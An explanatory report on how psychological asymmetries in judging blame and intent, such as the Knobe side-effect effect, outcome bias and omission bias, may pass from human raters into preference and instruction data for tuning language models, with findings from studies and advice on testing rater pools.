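# How raters' biases about blame and intent pass into preference and instruction data

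## Raters, training data and the biases in question

Companies tune language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using sample answers written by people and people's judgments of the models' answers. This report calls these people raters. Raters bring ordinary moral habits to the work, and psychologists have found biases in several of those habits. For example, what people think someone intended, and how much they blame him, can depend on whether things turned out well or badly, even when he knew and wanted the same things in both cases. If these biases enter the data, a model may learn them.

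The most studied example is in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), for which the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan public park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment, only about profit, and tells him to start the program. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story replaces "harm" with "help" and is otherwise almost identical. Of the people who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally.

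These stories form a matched pair, meaning two items that differ in a single respect. They show a tendency to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is harmful and unintentional when it is helpful, which is known as the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect. Knobe found the same pattern when he told 42 other people about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill, and whose order moves soldiers either into or out of the line of fire; 77% called the harmful effect intentional, and 30% called the helpful one intentional. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 points of blame for harm and 1.4 points of praise for help, on a scale from 0 to 6. These ratings correlated with the answers about intent (0.53), and Knobe suggested that the gap between blame and praise might explain the gap in intent.

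Later experiments, which Knobe reviewed in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, found the same pattern among Hindi speakers and four-year-olds, and when "decided to" replaced "intentionally". With "intended to", people generally disagreed in both stories, though less firmly in the harmful one. The choice of verb therefore affects how much people agree even when the asymmetry remains, which matters when wording labelling questions. Researchers still dispute whether the asymmetry is an error.

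### Four more asymmetries

The outcome effect is judging a decision more harshly because it ended badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart bypass. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the decision scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The students knew the odds, and their instructions were to rate the thinking that went into the decision.

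Baron and Hershey tested only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and found the effect again, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. The effect was also larger, perhaps partly because Baron and Hershey showed every student both endings, and many students remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one ending, which is also what a rater at work will normally see.

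The negativity effect is the tendency to give bad acts or features more weight than equally strong good ones. A rater shows it if she blames a man who burns down his house for the insurance more than she praises someone who pays a month's rent for a family facing eviction. People in pretests for Guglielmo and Malle's *Asymmetric morality* (2019) placed these two acts equally far from neutral. In the first study, 182 students rated five bad and five good acts on scales that ran to 5. Mean blame was 3.71 and mean praise 2.89, and the difference held when the researchers allowed for how bad or good each act seemed. Across all their studies, however, they call the support for stronger blame "somewhat weaker" than the support for the finding that people distinguish more finely between states of mind when they blame than when they praise. The students blamed someone more for intending a bad act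 than for merely thinking about it (3.75 against 3.45), but praised the intention and the thought of a good act about equally (2.79 and 2.81). *Which Matters More* offers a social explanation. A false accusation can lose the accuser friends or bring retaliation, while misplaced praise has few consequences for the person who gives it, so people can praise without looking closely.

Omission bias is judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) tested it with a story about a tennis player, John, who knows that his opponent is allergic to the cayenne pepper in a salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while his opponent orders it. Of 57 students, 37 rated John's silence less bad than his recommendation, and only one rated a silence worse. The students may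 have taken silence as a sign of weaker intent, so the researchers rewrote the story so that John is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it unprompted. Of 36 people, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same either way, and 10 of those 33 still judged the recommendation more immoral, while none judged it less immoral. This smaller share is hard to compare with the earlier one because the researchers left out the outcome and asked the question differently. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020) reports replicating omission bias with 313 people.

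Finally, people tend to name whoever broke a rule as the cause of a bad result, even when someone who kept the rules contributed just as much. In one case Knobe reviews, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and the receptionist later has no pen left to write down an important message. Most people say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar story about a merry-go-round horse that can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on against the rules, and the horse breaks under the weight of both. People tend to answer that Billy caused it to break.

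### How a model learns from raters

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and other unrelated web text. The fine-tuned model Tülu 3 405B names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The difference comes from fine-tuning, a further stage of training that raters can influence through two sorts of data.

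Instruction data consist of prompts with example responses. The model trains on them as it did before, by predicting the next piece of text, but all the text now has the form of a request and a good reply, and the model learns to imitate those replies.

Preference data record choices. In the usual arrangement, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, a person sees a query with two candidate answers from a model and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many such choices. This is a second model, whose only output is a score for any answer. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices: if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

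P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called Direct Preference Optimization. Both methods train on which answer won, and the rater's reasons for choosing it do not enter the formula.

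Most training recipes now add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. That stage doesn't need raters' opinions, but no checker exists for whether a flatmate meant to be rude, so training on questions like that still depends on preference data.

Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. A developer signs a contract with a data company, the two agree on detailed written instructions, and labels arrive in weekly batches. The mix of raters can differ sharply between parts of one dataset, so an asymmetry measured in one part may not hold in another. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences, raters in India made up 19.9% of those on the coding part but 2.8% of those on the general part. Raters in China made up 12.9% of those on the multilingual part, and none worked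 on the general part.

According to Lambert, machine-written text has largely replaced human writing in instruction data, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale. The shift is less clear for preference data, where the leading laboratories still treat human choices as a competitive advantage. Raters' biases are therefore most likely to enter directly through preference data. They may still reach instruction data indirectly, if the model that wrote the examples had learned from raters.

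### Where blame and intent enter the labels

Some datasets collect moral judgements directly. Nie and colleagues mention collections of anecdotes with verdicts, some from Reddit, and stories that separate norm, intention, action and consequence. More often, raters make such judgements while doing another task, as a few invented cases may show.

Suppose a rater has to label comments as meant to offend or not. One comment is a joke whose writer wanted to make his friends laugh, knew it would hurt a colleague, and did not care. The hurt is a side effect, as the environmental harm was for the chairman, and a rater who thinks as most of Knobe's respondents did will mark the joke as meant to offend. If the joke had cheered the colleague up instead, and the writer had cared just as little, the same rater would probably not say he meant to be kind.

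A rater may also have to decide whether a user means harm. For example, a user asks how to drain a pond on his land and adds that the frogs will die but that this doesn't bother him. If the rater thinks he intends to kill the frogs, she will prefer the answer that refuses or lectures him.

In a third task, the rater chooses between two pieces of advice about a quarrel between two flatmates. Both were running heaters when the fuse blew, but one had promised not to use hers in the evening. One answer tells her that she caused the blackout, and the other says that it took both heaters. A rater who sees the norm-breaker as the cause will find the first answer more accurate as well as more satisfying.

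The outcome effect can arise when raters score a whole piece of work by an AI assistant. For example, an assistant might book the cheaper of two equally punctual flights, which the airline then cancels. The booking was sound when it was made, but the rater reads about the cancellation before she scores the work. Her task resembles one that Baron and Hershey gave some of their subjects, who rated a decision maker's competence or their own willingness to let him decide for them. Both ratings were lower after a bad result. Omission bias could also affect her scores if she forgives an assistant that fails to mention a dangerous combination of medicines more readily than one that suggests it.

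How easily an auditor can detect these biases in the data depends on the form of the label. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists yes-or-no answers, comparisons and free comments. If raters gave yes-or-no labels on intent, an auditor with matched pairs of cases can count how often the labels differ. A comparison records only that one answer beat another, so the auditor has to infer the rater's view of blame or intent from many comparisons between answers that differ on that point.

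The wording of the task also matters. Cushman (2008) found that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on what the agent had in mind, while judgements of blame also depend on whether the agent caused harm. Raters would therefore give more weight to the outcome if a guideline asked who is to blame than if it asked whether the act was wrong.

### Four links between rater and model

An asymmetry passes from raters into a model only if the raters have it, their labels reflect it, the model learns it from those labels, and the model's behaviour changes as a result.

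The experiments above make it likely that raters have these habits, but the participants were students, people in a park and online workers answering a researcher's questionnaire. Professional raters are given detailed rules and label data every day. Lambert lists as open questions whether these workers follow their instructions or their own values, and whether repeated labelling shifts their preferences.

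A rater's side-effect effect, even a strong one, may not affect the data she produces. Many prompts don't involve anyone's conduct. When they do, she may prefer one answer because it is much clearer or better informed, whatever she thinks about intent. Written guidelines may also specify how she should judge intent.

Training can only learn patterns that recur. A reward model cannot distinguish a bias that raters share from any other feature of a good answer, but much of the effect cancels out when raters' biases point in different directions. Lambert notes that some biases in preference data, such as choosing an answer for its opening words, can easily pass to the final model. Those biases are about style and turn up in nearly every pair. Judgements of blame come up far less often, so biases about blame may not pass on as easily.

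*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures the change in behaviour directly. It reports a larger intent gap in fine-tuned models than in their base versions, where the intent gap is the mean intent rating for harmful side effects minus the mean for matched helpful ones. Biased labels would produce that result, but other causes might too. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to answer questions, and the base model has already been trained on a lot of human writing in which people blame one another. Under what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, fine-tuning mostly amplifies what the base model can already do. The asymmetry could therefore have been present in the base model, and the raters' labels may have only brought it out or had no effect on it.

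## Deciding which asymmetries count as errors

Suppose an auditor finds that raters label harmful side effects as intentional and matched helpful ones as unintentional. The matched pairs show that the badness of the side effect changed the label, but not whether it should have. That depends on what "intentional" means and what the label is for. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about the meaning since Knobe published his chairman story. Some of their explanations imply that the raters used the word correctly, while others imply that they let blame affect a judgement of fact or said something they did not quite believe.

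### Explanations of the side-effect effect

Knobe thinks that people who answer this way are using the word competently. In *Intentional action in folk psychology* (2003), he reported four experiments, ruled out several alternative explanations and concluded that considerations of good and bad play a part in the ordinary concept of intentional action. In his view, whether a side effect is intentional depends partly on whether it is bad, just as whether a plant is a weed depends partly on whether anyone wants it there.

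Other researchers also regard the asymmetry as sensible, but trace it to norms or causes. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) summarise the philosopher Richard Holton's proposal that a person breaks a norm intentionally if he knows he is breaking it, but keeps one intentionally only if it guides him. The chairman knew he would harm the environment, which is enough for breaking a norm intentionally, but no concern for the environment guided him when he helped it. In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien defends a causal account, on which people call an outcome intentional if the agent's desire or attitude was a strong cause of it. This would also explain the chairman case. Had he cared about the environment, he would probably have stopped the harmful program but still approved the helpful one, so his indifference contributed only to the harm.

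The psychologist Mark Alicke offers a less charitable explanation, the culpable control model. As Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) describe it in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, people respond to a bad outcome by blaming someone and then judge that person's state of mind in a way that justifies the blame. The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer has used this model to explain the side-effect effect, and sees a danger for jury trials. If Nadelhoffer is right, raters are mistaken by their own standards, because they think they are reporting what the chairman had in mind when their labels partly reflect how angry he made them.

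On this view, people who blame the chairman more should be more likely to say that he acted intentionally. Hindriks, Douven and Singmann (2016), in *A New Angle on the Knobe Effect*, found this for the harmful program, but found no link between praise and intent for the helpful one. They took this as evidence against explaining both halves of the effect by the amount of blame or praise. Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz (2018), in *Objective and epistemic gradability*, did find a link with praise, in a Polish experiment with 1,074 people and an English one with 306, though in the Polish data it was much weaker than the link with blame. They estimated that a study the size of the original, with 150 people per story, would detect a link that weak only about 60% of the time. The first study's failure to find a link with praise is therefore poor evidence against the blame account. The link with blame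 is not strong evidence for the account either, because a correlation does not show which judgement came first.

A story in which nobody deserves blame is a better test. Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz discuss one by Knobe and Mendlow, in which a chief executive starts a program that will raise sales in Massachusetts and lower them in New Jersey. Of its readers, 80% said she deserved neither blame nor praise, yet 75% said she had lowered the New Jersey sales intentionally, so blame can hardly explain their answers. Hindriks replies that the executive may have been in favour of the drop in New Jersey as part of her plan, but this isn't clear from the story.

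Researchers have also varied how bad the side effect is, because a worse harm should attract more blame and so, on Alicke's model, seem more intentional. In *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?*, Oda (2023) made the consequences in the lieutenant story more severe and found no change in intent ratings, which depended only on whether the effect was good or bad. Experiments with five grades of outcome, from very bad to very good, suggest instead that intent ratings also depend on how good or bad the outcome is. The question is open, so an auditor should not assume that mild and grave harms will produce the same intent gap.

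Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed that people's answers express blame. Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally would sound like excusing him, so people say that he did, whatever they believe about his intentions. If so, they should stop saying this once they can condemn him in another way. Lindauer and Southwood (2021) gave people a way to do so by asking whether they agreed with a single sentence saying that the chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment, but that he knowingly harmed it, is morally responsible and should be blamed. People agreed with this about as readily as others agreed that he had not intentionally helped the environment, and the asymmetry seemed to disappear.

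In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler suspected that people had accepted the sentence because they wanted to endorse its second half, so they split it into two statements. Fifty-four people first rated the statement that the chairman knowingly harmed the environment and should be blamed, and then the statement that he harmed it intentionally. Even after blaming him, they tended to agree that he had acted intentionally, and nobody agreed that he was to blame but denied that he had acted intentionally. In another experiment, 67 people ranked four statements. The statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and knowingly and was to blame was the favourite of 52%, while 21% preferred the version in which he did so knowingly but not intentionally. The samples are small, but the results are strong evidence against the desire to blame him as the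 main explanation.

When 50 people saw all four statements together and rated each, half agreed both with the statement that the harm was intentional and with the statement that it was not, which puzzled Sytsma and colleagues. A possible reason is that "intentionally" has two senses. The narrow sense requires wanting the result or choosing it as a means, while the wide sense also covers harm that someone causes knowingly and is to blame for. If so, two raters could agree on every fact about the chairman and still give opposite labels.

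Guglielmo and Malle's *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) supports the idea that a yes-or-no question hides this distinction. When people could choose among several descriptions of an action, they rarely described a bad side effect as intentional. They distinguished between causing it "knowingly" and causing it "intentionally", even when the act was immoral. Guglielmo and Malle conclude that blame does not distort judgements of intent at all. This is hard to reconcile with the rankings that Sytsma and colleagues collected, but the tasks differed. Both of the leading statements in the ranking task included "knowingly", so nobody had to choose between the two words.

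Polish has no exact equivalent of "intentionally", so a translator has to choose among approximate words. Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz gave separate groups different wordings of the question about the chairman.

| Wording (Polish) | Said yes, harm | Said yes, help |
|---|---|---|
| No adverb: did he harm/help? | 94% | 78% |
| Knowingly (*świadomie*) | 90% | 52% |
| Deliberately (*z rozmysłem*) | 84% | 6% |
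| Intentionally, used only of bad acts (*umyślnie*) | 80% | 20% |
| Purposefully (*celowo*) | 51% | 11% |
| Intended to (*zamierzał*) | 39% | 5% |

The asymmetry appears in every row, but the majority label for the harmful act would change from yes to no if the question used "intended to" instead of "deliberately". In the top row, some people doubted that the chairman had "helped" the environment at all, so part of the asymmetry may have nothing to do with intent. The asymmetry also remains with "knowingly", although the vice-president told the chairman equally plainly in both stories what would happen.

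### Whether the outcome should count

Researchers have more direct evidence of what people think of the outcome effect on reflection, because they have asked people to judge a lucky and an unlucky person together. In a story from Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Anna and Beth are each about to bath a two-year-old son. When the phone rings, each tells her son to stand by the full tub and leaves him for five minutes. Beth returns to find her son still standing there, but Anna finds that hers has drowned.

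People who read only Anna's story judged her more harshly than people who read only Beth's story judged Beth. When 95 people read both, 87% gave the two mothers the same rating for blame and 89% the same rating for wrongness, but only 64% gave them the same punishment. A story about a toymaker who fails to test his paint for lead produced similar figures among 320 people: 83% for blame, 89% for wrongness and 55% for punishment. When Kneer and Machery also asked them in the abstract about two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind and differ only in luck, 83% agreed that the two were equally blameworthy and 64% that they deserved equal punishment.

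Most people probably do not stand by the extra blame they give to the unlucky, while a large minority do stand by the extra punishment. Seeing the two stories side by side could instead have revealed the experiment's purpose and led people to copy their first rating to look consistent. But then they would have copied their punishment rating too, and over a third did not.

To find out where the extra blame comes from, Kneer and Machery gave each of 566 people one version of the bath story and asked what the mother knew and how likely an accident had been. The outcome made no significant difference to what people thought she knew or believed. But those who read that the boy had died put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among the rest, and agreed more strongly that she should have seen the danger. In the toymaker story, once the analysis controlled for these judgements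 of risk and negligence, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on blame or wrongness, though it still affected punishment.

Kneer and Machery call the extra blame a performance error, meaning that people misapply a standard they hold. Under that standard, blame depends on how risky the act was at the time, but knowing the outcome leads people to overestimate that risk.

Nobes and colleagues agree that negligence links the outcome to the punishment but are not convinced that this is an error. In their story, a man called Garmess comes home and hears noises upstairs, though he knows his family is away. He takes a weapon and kills the man he finds, who turns out to be either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 300 participants gave him two more points of punishment for killing the boyfriend, and ratings of his negligence accounted for about 1.7 of those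 points. Nobes and colleagues suggest that participants who read about the boyfriend learned that the visitor could be innocent, and so that Garmess should have called out first, while those who read about the burglar had no reason to consider this.

Alicke's model would reverse the order, with people blaming Garmess for the death first and then finding him negligent. A second experiment, with 241 people, included a version in which Garmess has no weapon and only calls out. The startled man falls downstairs, and he is either the boyfriend, who dies, or the burglar, who runs off unhurt. The ending made no significant difference to blame, wrongness or punishment, but it should have if a death were enough to make people look for someone to blame. Nobes and colleagues still accept that blame may also influence judgements of negligence. When Garmess was armed, punishment depended directly on the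 outcome, and most people gave him little or none if nobody was hurt, however careless they thought him.

These results conflict with Cushman's finding that blame, unlike wrongness, depends on the harm caused. The wording of the questions may explain the conflict. Cushman asked how much blame a person deserved, which people may take to mean blame for the result, while the later researchers asked how blameworthy a person was for their action.

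Raters' judgments also depend on what the story says about care. Nobes and Martin, in *They Should Have Known Better*, told 343 people about a driver who steers through a pile of leaves that hides either some sticks or two children. Some participants read nothing about how careful she had been, and others read that she was careful, negligent or reckless. Her level of care affected blame much more than the outcome did (0.31 against 0.02 on partial eta squared, a measure of effect size), but the outcome affected punishment more (0.56 against 0.15). People who read nothing about her care blamed her about as much as those who read that she was negligent.

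An auditor who finds harsher blame after bad outcomes should check what the raters knew. If the item states the risk and the precautions, the outcome is no further evidence of carelessness, and the extra blame is hard to defend. If the item leaves them out, raters may have reasonably inferred carelessness from the outcome. For example, suppose an AI assistant books a flight that the airline then cancels. A rater who knows only about the cancellation may reasonably wonder whether the airline was unreliable, but that doubt isn't justified if the rater has seen the airline's good record.

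### Three targets for a dataset

Which labels are wrong depends on the dataset's purpose, so even a complete explanation of these effects would not settle the question. A company that wants to predict how the public will react to an announcement needs labels that record what people say. An assistant that advises people about their quarrels might do better with labels that people would endorse on reflection. A tool that sorts incident reports needs labels that follow a stated rule, such as a legal definition of intent. The correct label for the chairman's case differs across these purposes.

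If the labels are meant to match what people say, the harm should be labeled intentional and the help unintentional, since large majorities of Knobe's respondents said so. A rater who labels the two stories alike departs from common usage, and a correction that closed the intent gap would make the dataset less accurate. Recording only the majority label would also be somewhat inaccurate, because about a fifth of the people who read each story disagreed with it. The Polish figures show that the target must also specify the question, the language and the population.

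Reflection doesn't settle how to apply the word "intentional". As a label for the harmful story, it is wrong if Guglielmo and Malle are right that people prefer "knowingly" when they have the choice, and correct if the rankings in Sytsma and colleagues show what people really think. On Holton's account, a rater could compare the two stories and still have a good reason to label them differently. It is easier to judge answers to the narrower questions of whether the chairman knew what would happen and whether he was aiming at it. In both stories, he knew what would happen and was aiming at profit. A rater who says that he knowingly harmed the environment but did not knowingly help it would have trouble defending the difference with both stories in front of her.

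The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute wrote for US states, provides one stated rule. Under the code, a person causes a result purposely if causing it is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. Assuming that the chairman believed his vice-president, he acted knowingly but not purposely in both stories. If "intentional" means "purposely", the usual label for the harm is wrong and the usual label for the help is right. If "intentional" also covers any result that a person foresees as certain, the label for the help is wrong instead. Under both rules the intent gap should be zero, so an auditor cannot use the size of the gap to decide which label to correct.

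A rule can also require an asymmetry. *Moral Bookkeeping* (2023) states that people deserve praise only for good results they meant to produce, but can deserve blame for bad results they did not mean to produce. Raters who followed this principle could blame the chairman for the harm and refuse to praise him for the help, while still saying that he aimed at neither. In their labels, a gap between blame and praise would be correct, but a gap in purpose would be an error.

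The targets also differ on Anna and Beth. When each person reads about only one of the mothers, Anna is blamed more, so a dataset of what people say should record that difference. On reflection, most people would blame the two equally, though many would still punish Anna more. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is negligent if she "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and the risk of leaving a small child beside a full bath was the same for both. A rule about punishment could still treat them differently. As Kneer and Machery point out, most Western legal systems punish reckless drivers more harshly when they have hit someone.

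A written rule gives the auditor a standard, but raters may not follow it. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) surveyed professional judges, whose work depends on written definitions, and found that they too rated very bad side effects as more intentional than somewhat bad ones.

Preference data seldom include a standard for judging intent, and raters' instructions may not specify whether to use the ordinary sense of the word or a legal one. A user might want to drain his pond and not mind that the frogs will die. Many people would say he intends to kill them. Under a rule that requires purpose, he doesn't, and it would be a mistake to refuse him on the assumption that he wants to kill frogs. The auditor has to decide which sense the model should learn before counting the rater's choice as an error.

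## Measuring the asymmetries in a pool of raters

No published study appears to have measured the side-effect effect, or any other asymmetry in blame or intent, among people who label data for a living. Once an auditor has decided what the labels should record, they can run a short experiment to test directly how the raters in a pool judge.

### Designing the test

The auditor writes several matched pairs of stories in which someone knowingly causes a side effect that he does not care about, bad in one version and good in the other. The auditor then randomly assigns each rater one version of each story. The two groups of raters differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the story.

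Ordinary labelling work doesn't guarantee that different groups of raters see similar comments. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four collections of harmful-language labels. In one of them, Hindu raters seemed less inclined than others to call a comment hateful if it was full of slang, misspellings or non-Latin letters. However, more Hindu raters had received comments of this kind, and Maurer and colleagues attributed the result to an accident of sampling.

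After reading a story, each rater answers one question about intent and another about blame, or about praise if the side effect was good. If the questions are yes-or-no, the auditor can count yes as 1 and no as 0, so the intent gap is the difference between two percentages. A rating scale picks up smaller differences and lets the auditor compare raters with models that give ratings. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that people gave harmful side effects a mean intent rating of 7.62 and helpful ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15. That figure is a fair benchmark only for raters who read the same stories and use the same scale.

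The wording of the praise question affects the answers. Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025), in *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, asked people how far they agreed, from −3 to 3, that the chairman "did the right thing". Their non-autistic participants gave him −2.62 for the harmful program and 1.63 for the helpful one, so they approved of the helpful decision. Knobe's respondents, who had to say how much praise the chairman deserved, gave him very little. These answers are compatible because starting a program that raises profits and helps the environment is a good decision, even if a man who cares only about the profits earns no credit for it. An auditor who wants to measure praise should therefore ask about the person rather than the decision.

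Hernández-Conde and Vicente asked about the decision before the intention. A rater who has just condemned someone may be more likely to say that he acted intentionally, so it is safer to reverse the order for half of the raters.

One story is not enough to measure an asymmetry, because the gap may differ from story to story. Knobe's two stories produced gaps of 59 and 47 points, but according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs his experiments, only 39 people read each version of the chairman story and 21 read each version of the lieutenant story. With groups this small, the 95% interval (a range calculated so that 95 out of 100 such ranges contain the true figure) extends about 18 points either way for the chairman story and 27 for the lieutenant story. The two stories may therefore have the same gap or very different ones.

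Hernández-Conde and Vicente compared the chairman story with two others. In the first, a mayor replaces the street furniture to make the city look modern, knowing that this will make it uglier or more beautiful overall, depending on the version. In the second, a candidate answers the opposition with an argument that will give voters a wrong or a right idea of the economy. Each of 198 people read one version of each story, mixed with six unrelated stories. The table shows the share who said the side effect was intentional.

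| Story | Non-autistic, bad effect | Non-autistic, good effect | Autistic, bad effect | Autistic, good effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 82% | 12% | 92% | 13% |
| Street furniture | 65% | 34% | 85% | 31% |
| Economic argument | 74% | 26% | 87% | 53% |

Among the non-autistic participants, the gap was 70 points for the environment but 31 for the street furniture. They also judged the mayor's ugly choice much less harshly than the chairman's harmful one (−1.04 against −2.62), so the gap may depend on how bad the side effect seems. An auditor who used only the chairman story could overestimate the effect on labels for rude jokes or quarrels between flatmates. It is better to write new stories that resemble the raters' usual material, such as one about a joke that either hurts a colleague or cheers him up. This also avoids the risk that some raters already know the chairman story.

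The autistic group had its smallest gap on the economic argument, because over half of them said that the candidate had intentionally given voters the right idea. Autism may not be the reason, since the two groups also differed in language and recruitment. Hernández-Conde and Vicente recruited the 99 autistic participants, all native English speakers, on Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and paid them £3 each. The other 99 were volunteers from Spanish universities, most of whom read the English stories in a second language. Researchers also hire raters on Prolific, so the autistic group is the group in these experiments most like working raters, but a group chosen for a diagnosis does not represent a whole pool.

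Some participants may have misunderstood the stories. Hernández-Conde and Vicente gave 39 other people 12 scenarios and asked whether an event in each was a side effect or a means to an end. The answers were wrong 24% of the time. In one scenario, a mayor diverts a river through the city centre to make it more beautiful, and the city later floods. Of those who read it, 23% said the flood was a means to some end.

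Misreading can make the gap look smaller than it is. If a quarter of the raters answered at random, a true gap of 83 points would shrink to about 62. The auditor can check for misreading by asking, after the main questions, what the character knew and what he was trying to achieve. Discarding everyone who fails the check is risky, because if one version is harder to understand, the two remaining groups will no longer be alike. The auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the gap both with and without these raters.

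The auditor also has to choose between showing each rater one version of a story and showing both. Showing one version is closer to ordinary labelling and measures the habit that reaches the labels. Showing both measures whether raters stand by the difference in blame, and most people then even out their blame, as Kneer and Machery found with the two mothers. One test can measure the habit in a first round and what raters think on comparison in a second. With ten stories, a rater first reads the bad version of five and the good version of the other five, while another rater gets the reverse. In the second round, each rater reads the versions she missed.

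The same procedure works for the other asymmetries if the auditor changes what differs within each pair. For the outcome effect, only the ending changes, and both versions state the risk and precautions. For omission bias, the character either causes the harm or lets it happen, with the same knowledge and aim in both versions. For the tendency to name the rule-breaker as the cause, only whether the character has permission to act changes.

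### The side-effect effect in a random sample of Germans

*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) gives the best estimate of the gap in a general population. The study put a shortened chairman story in a German household survey of a random sample of the population, which few earlier experimenters could get. Of the 2,295 people in the analysis, 1,152 read that the environment was harmed and 1,143 that it was helped. Each person rated the chairman's blame or praise from 1 (none) to 6, then answered yes or no when asked whether he had acted intentionally (*absichtlich*).

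Of the respondents, 90.5% judged the harm intentional and 7.5% judged the help intentional, a gap of 83 points (95% interval 81 to 85). Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found no higher figure for the harm in the earlier chairman studies they compared, and only one lower figure for the help. They suggest that the earlier samples may have been unrepresentative, or that countries may differ. An auditor should therefore not expect a pool of American or Indian raters to match the German figures.

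Mean blame was 5.18 and mean praise was 2.44. As a share of the available scale, blame was 84% and praise 29%, compared with 80% and 23% in Knobe's experiments. The difference between blame and praise was about the same in Germany as in Knobe's experiments, although the intent gap was much larger in Germany.

People who thought the chairman had acted intentionally blamed him more (5.34 against 3.70) and also praised him more (3.90 against 2.32). The link with praise was almost as strong as the link with blame, which counts against the finding by Hindriks and colleagues that intent has no link with praise. But the link with praise rests on only 86 people who said he had helped the environment intentionally.

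Schmidt-Petri and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much the answers differed between kinds of people, holding their other characteristics fixed. The table gives the main results in percentage points. The first two columns of figures show the change in the share who said "intentional", and the last shows the resulting change in the gap.

| Characteristic | Harm | Help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
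| Woman, compared with man | +2.5 | −2.2 | +4.7 |
| Managerial position | +4.6 | −6.0 | +10.7 |
| First-generation immigrant, compared with native | −9.6 | +10.7 | −20.3 |
| Second-generation immigrant, compared with native | +1.3 | −1.7 | +3.0 |
| Member of a religious community | −5.3 | +1.8 | −7.1 |
| Child under nine at home | −1.4 | +11.6 | −13.0 |

Personality made no detectable difference to judgements of intent. A one-point difference on any of the Big Five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, changed the gap by at most 1.3 points. But more agreeable people praised the chairman slightly less for helping, by 0.12 points on the six-point scale for each point of agreeableness.

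These comparisons need caution because Schmidt-Petri and colleagues did not correct for making many of them. They describe the results as hypotheses for others to test. Their regression tests 18 differences in the gap, so about one would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which is strict, divides that threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.28% here. In a rough check using the published standard errors, the differences for managers and first-generation immigrants easily pass the stricter threshold, but those for religion (about 0.9%), young children (about 2%) and gender (about 5%) do not.

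Gender has a clearer link with blame. Women gave the chairman 0.27 points more blame for the harm than men did, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. First-generation immigrants gave him 0.55 points less blame than natives did.

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues suggest that first-generation immigrants may hold different moral norms or may find the language harder. The figures fit the language explanation well. If a quarter of these immigrants had answered at random and the rest had answered like native Germans, their two rates would have moved by almost exactly the amounts in the table. The lack of a clear difference among second-generation immigrants also supports this explanation, though neither fact rules out different norms. An auditor should therefore test raters in the language they work in, and check that they have understood, before concluding that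 some of them are less biased.

Managers differ in the opposite direction. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues think managers may find it easier to see the situation as the chairman does, but more careful reading would also push both rates towards the extremes.

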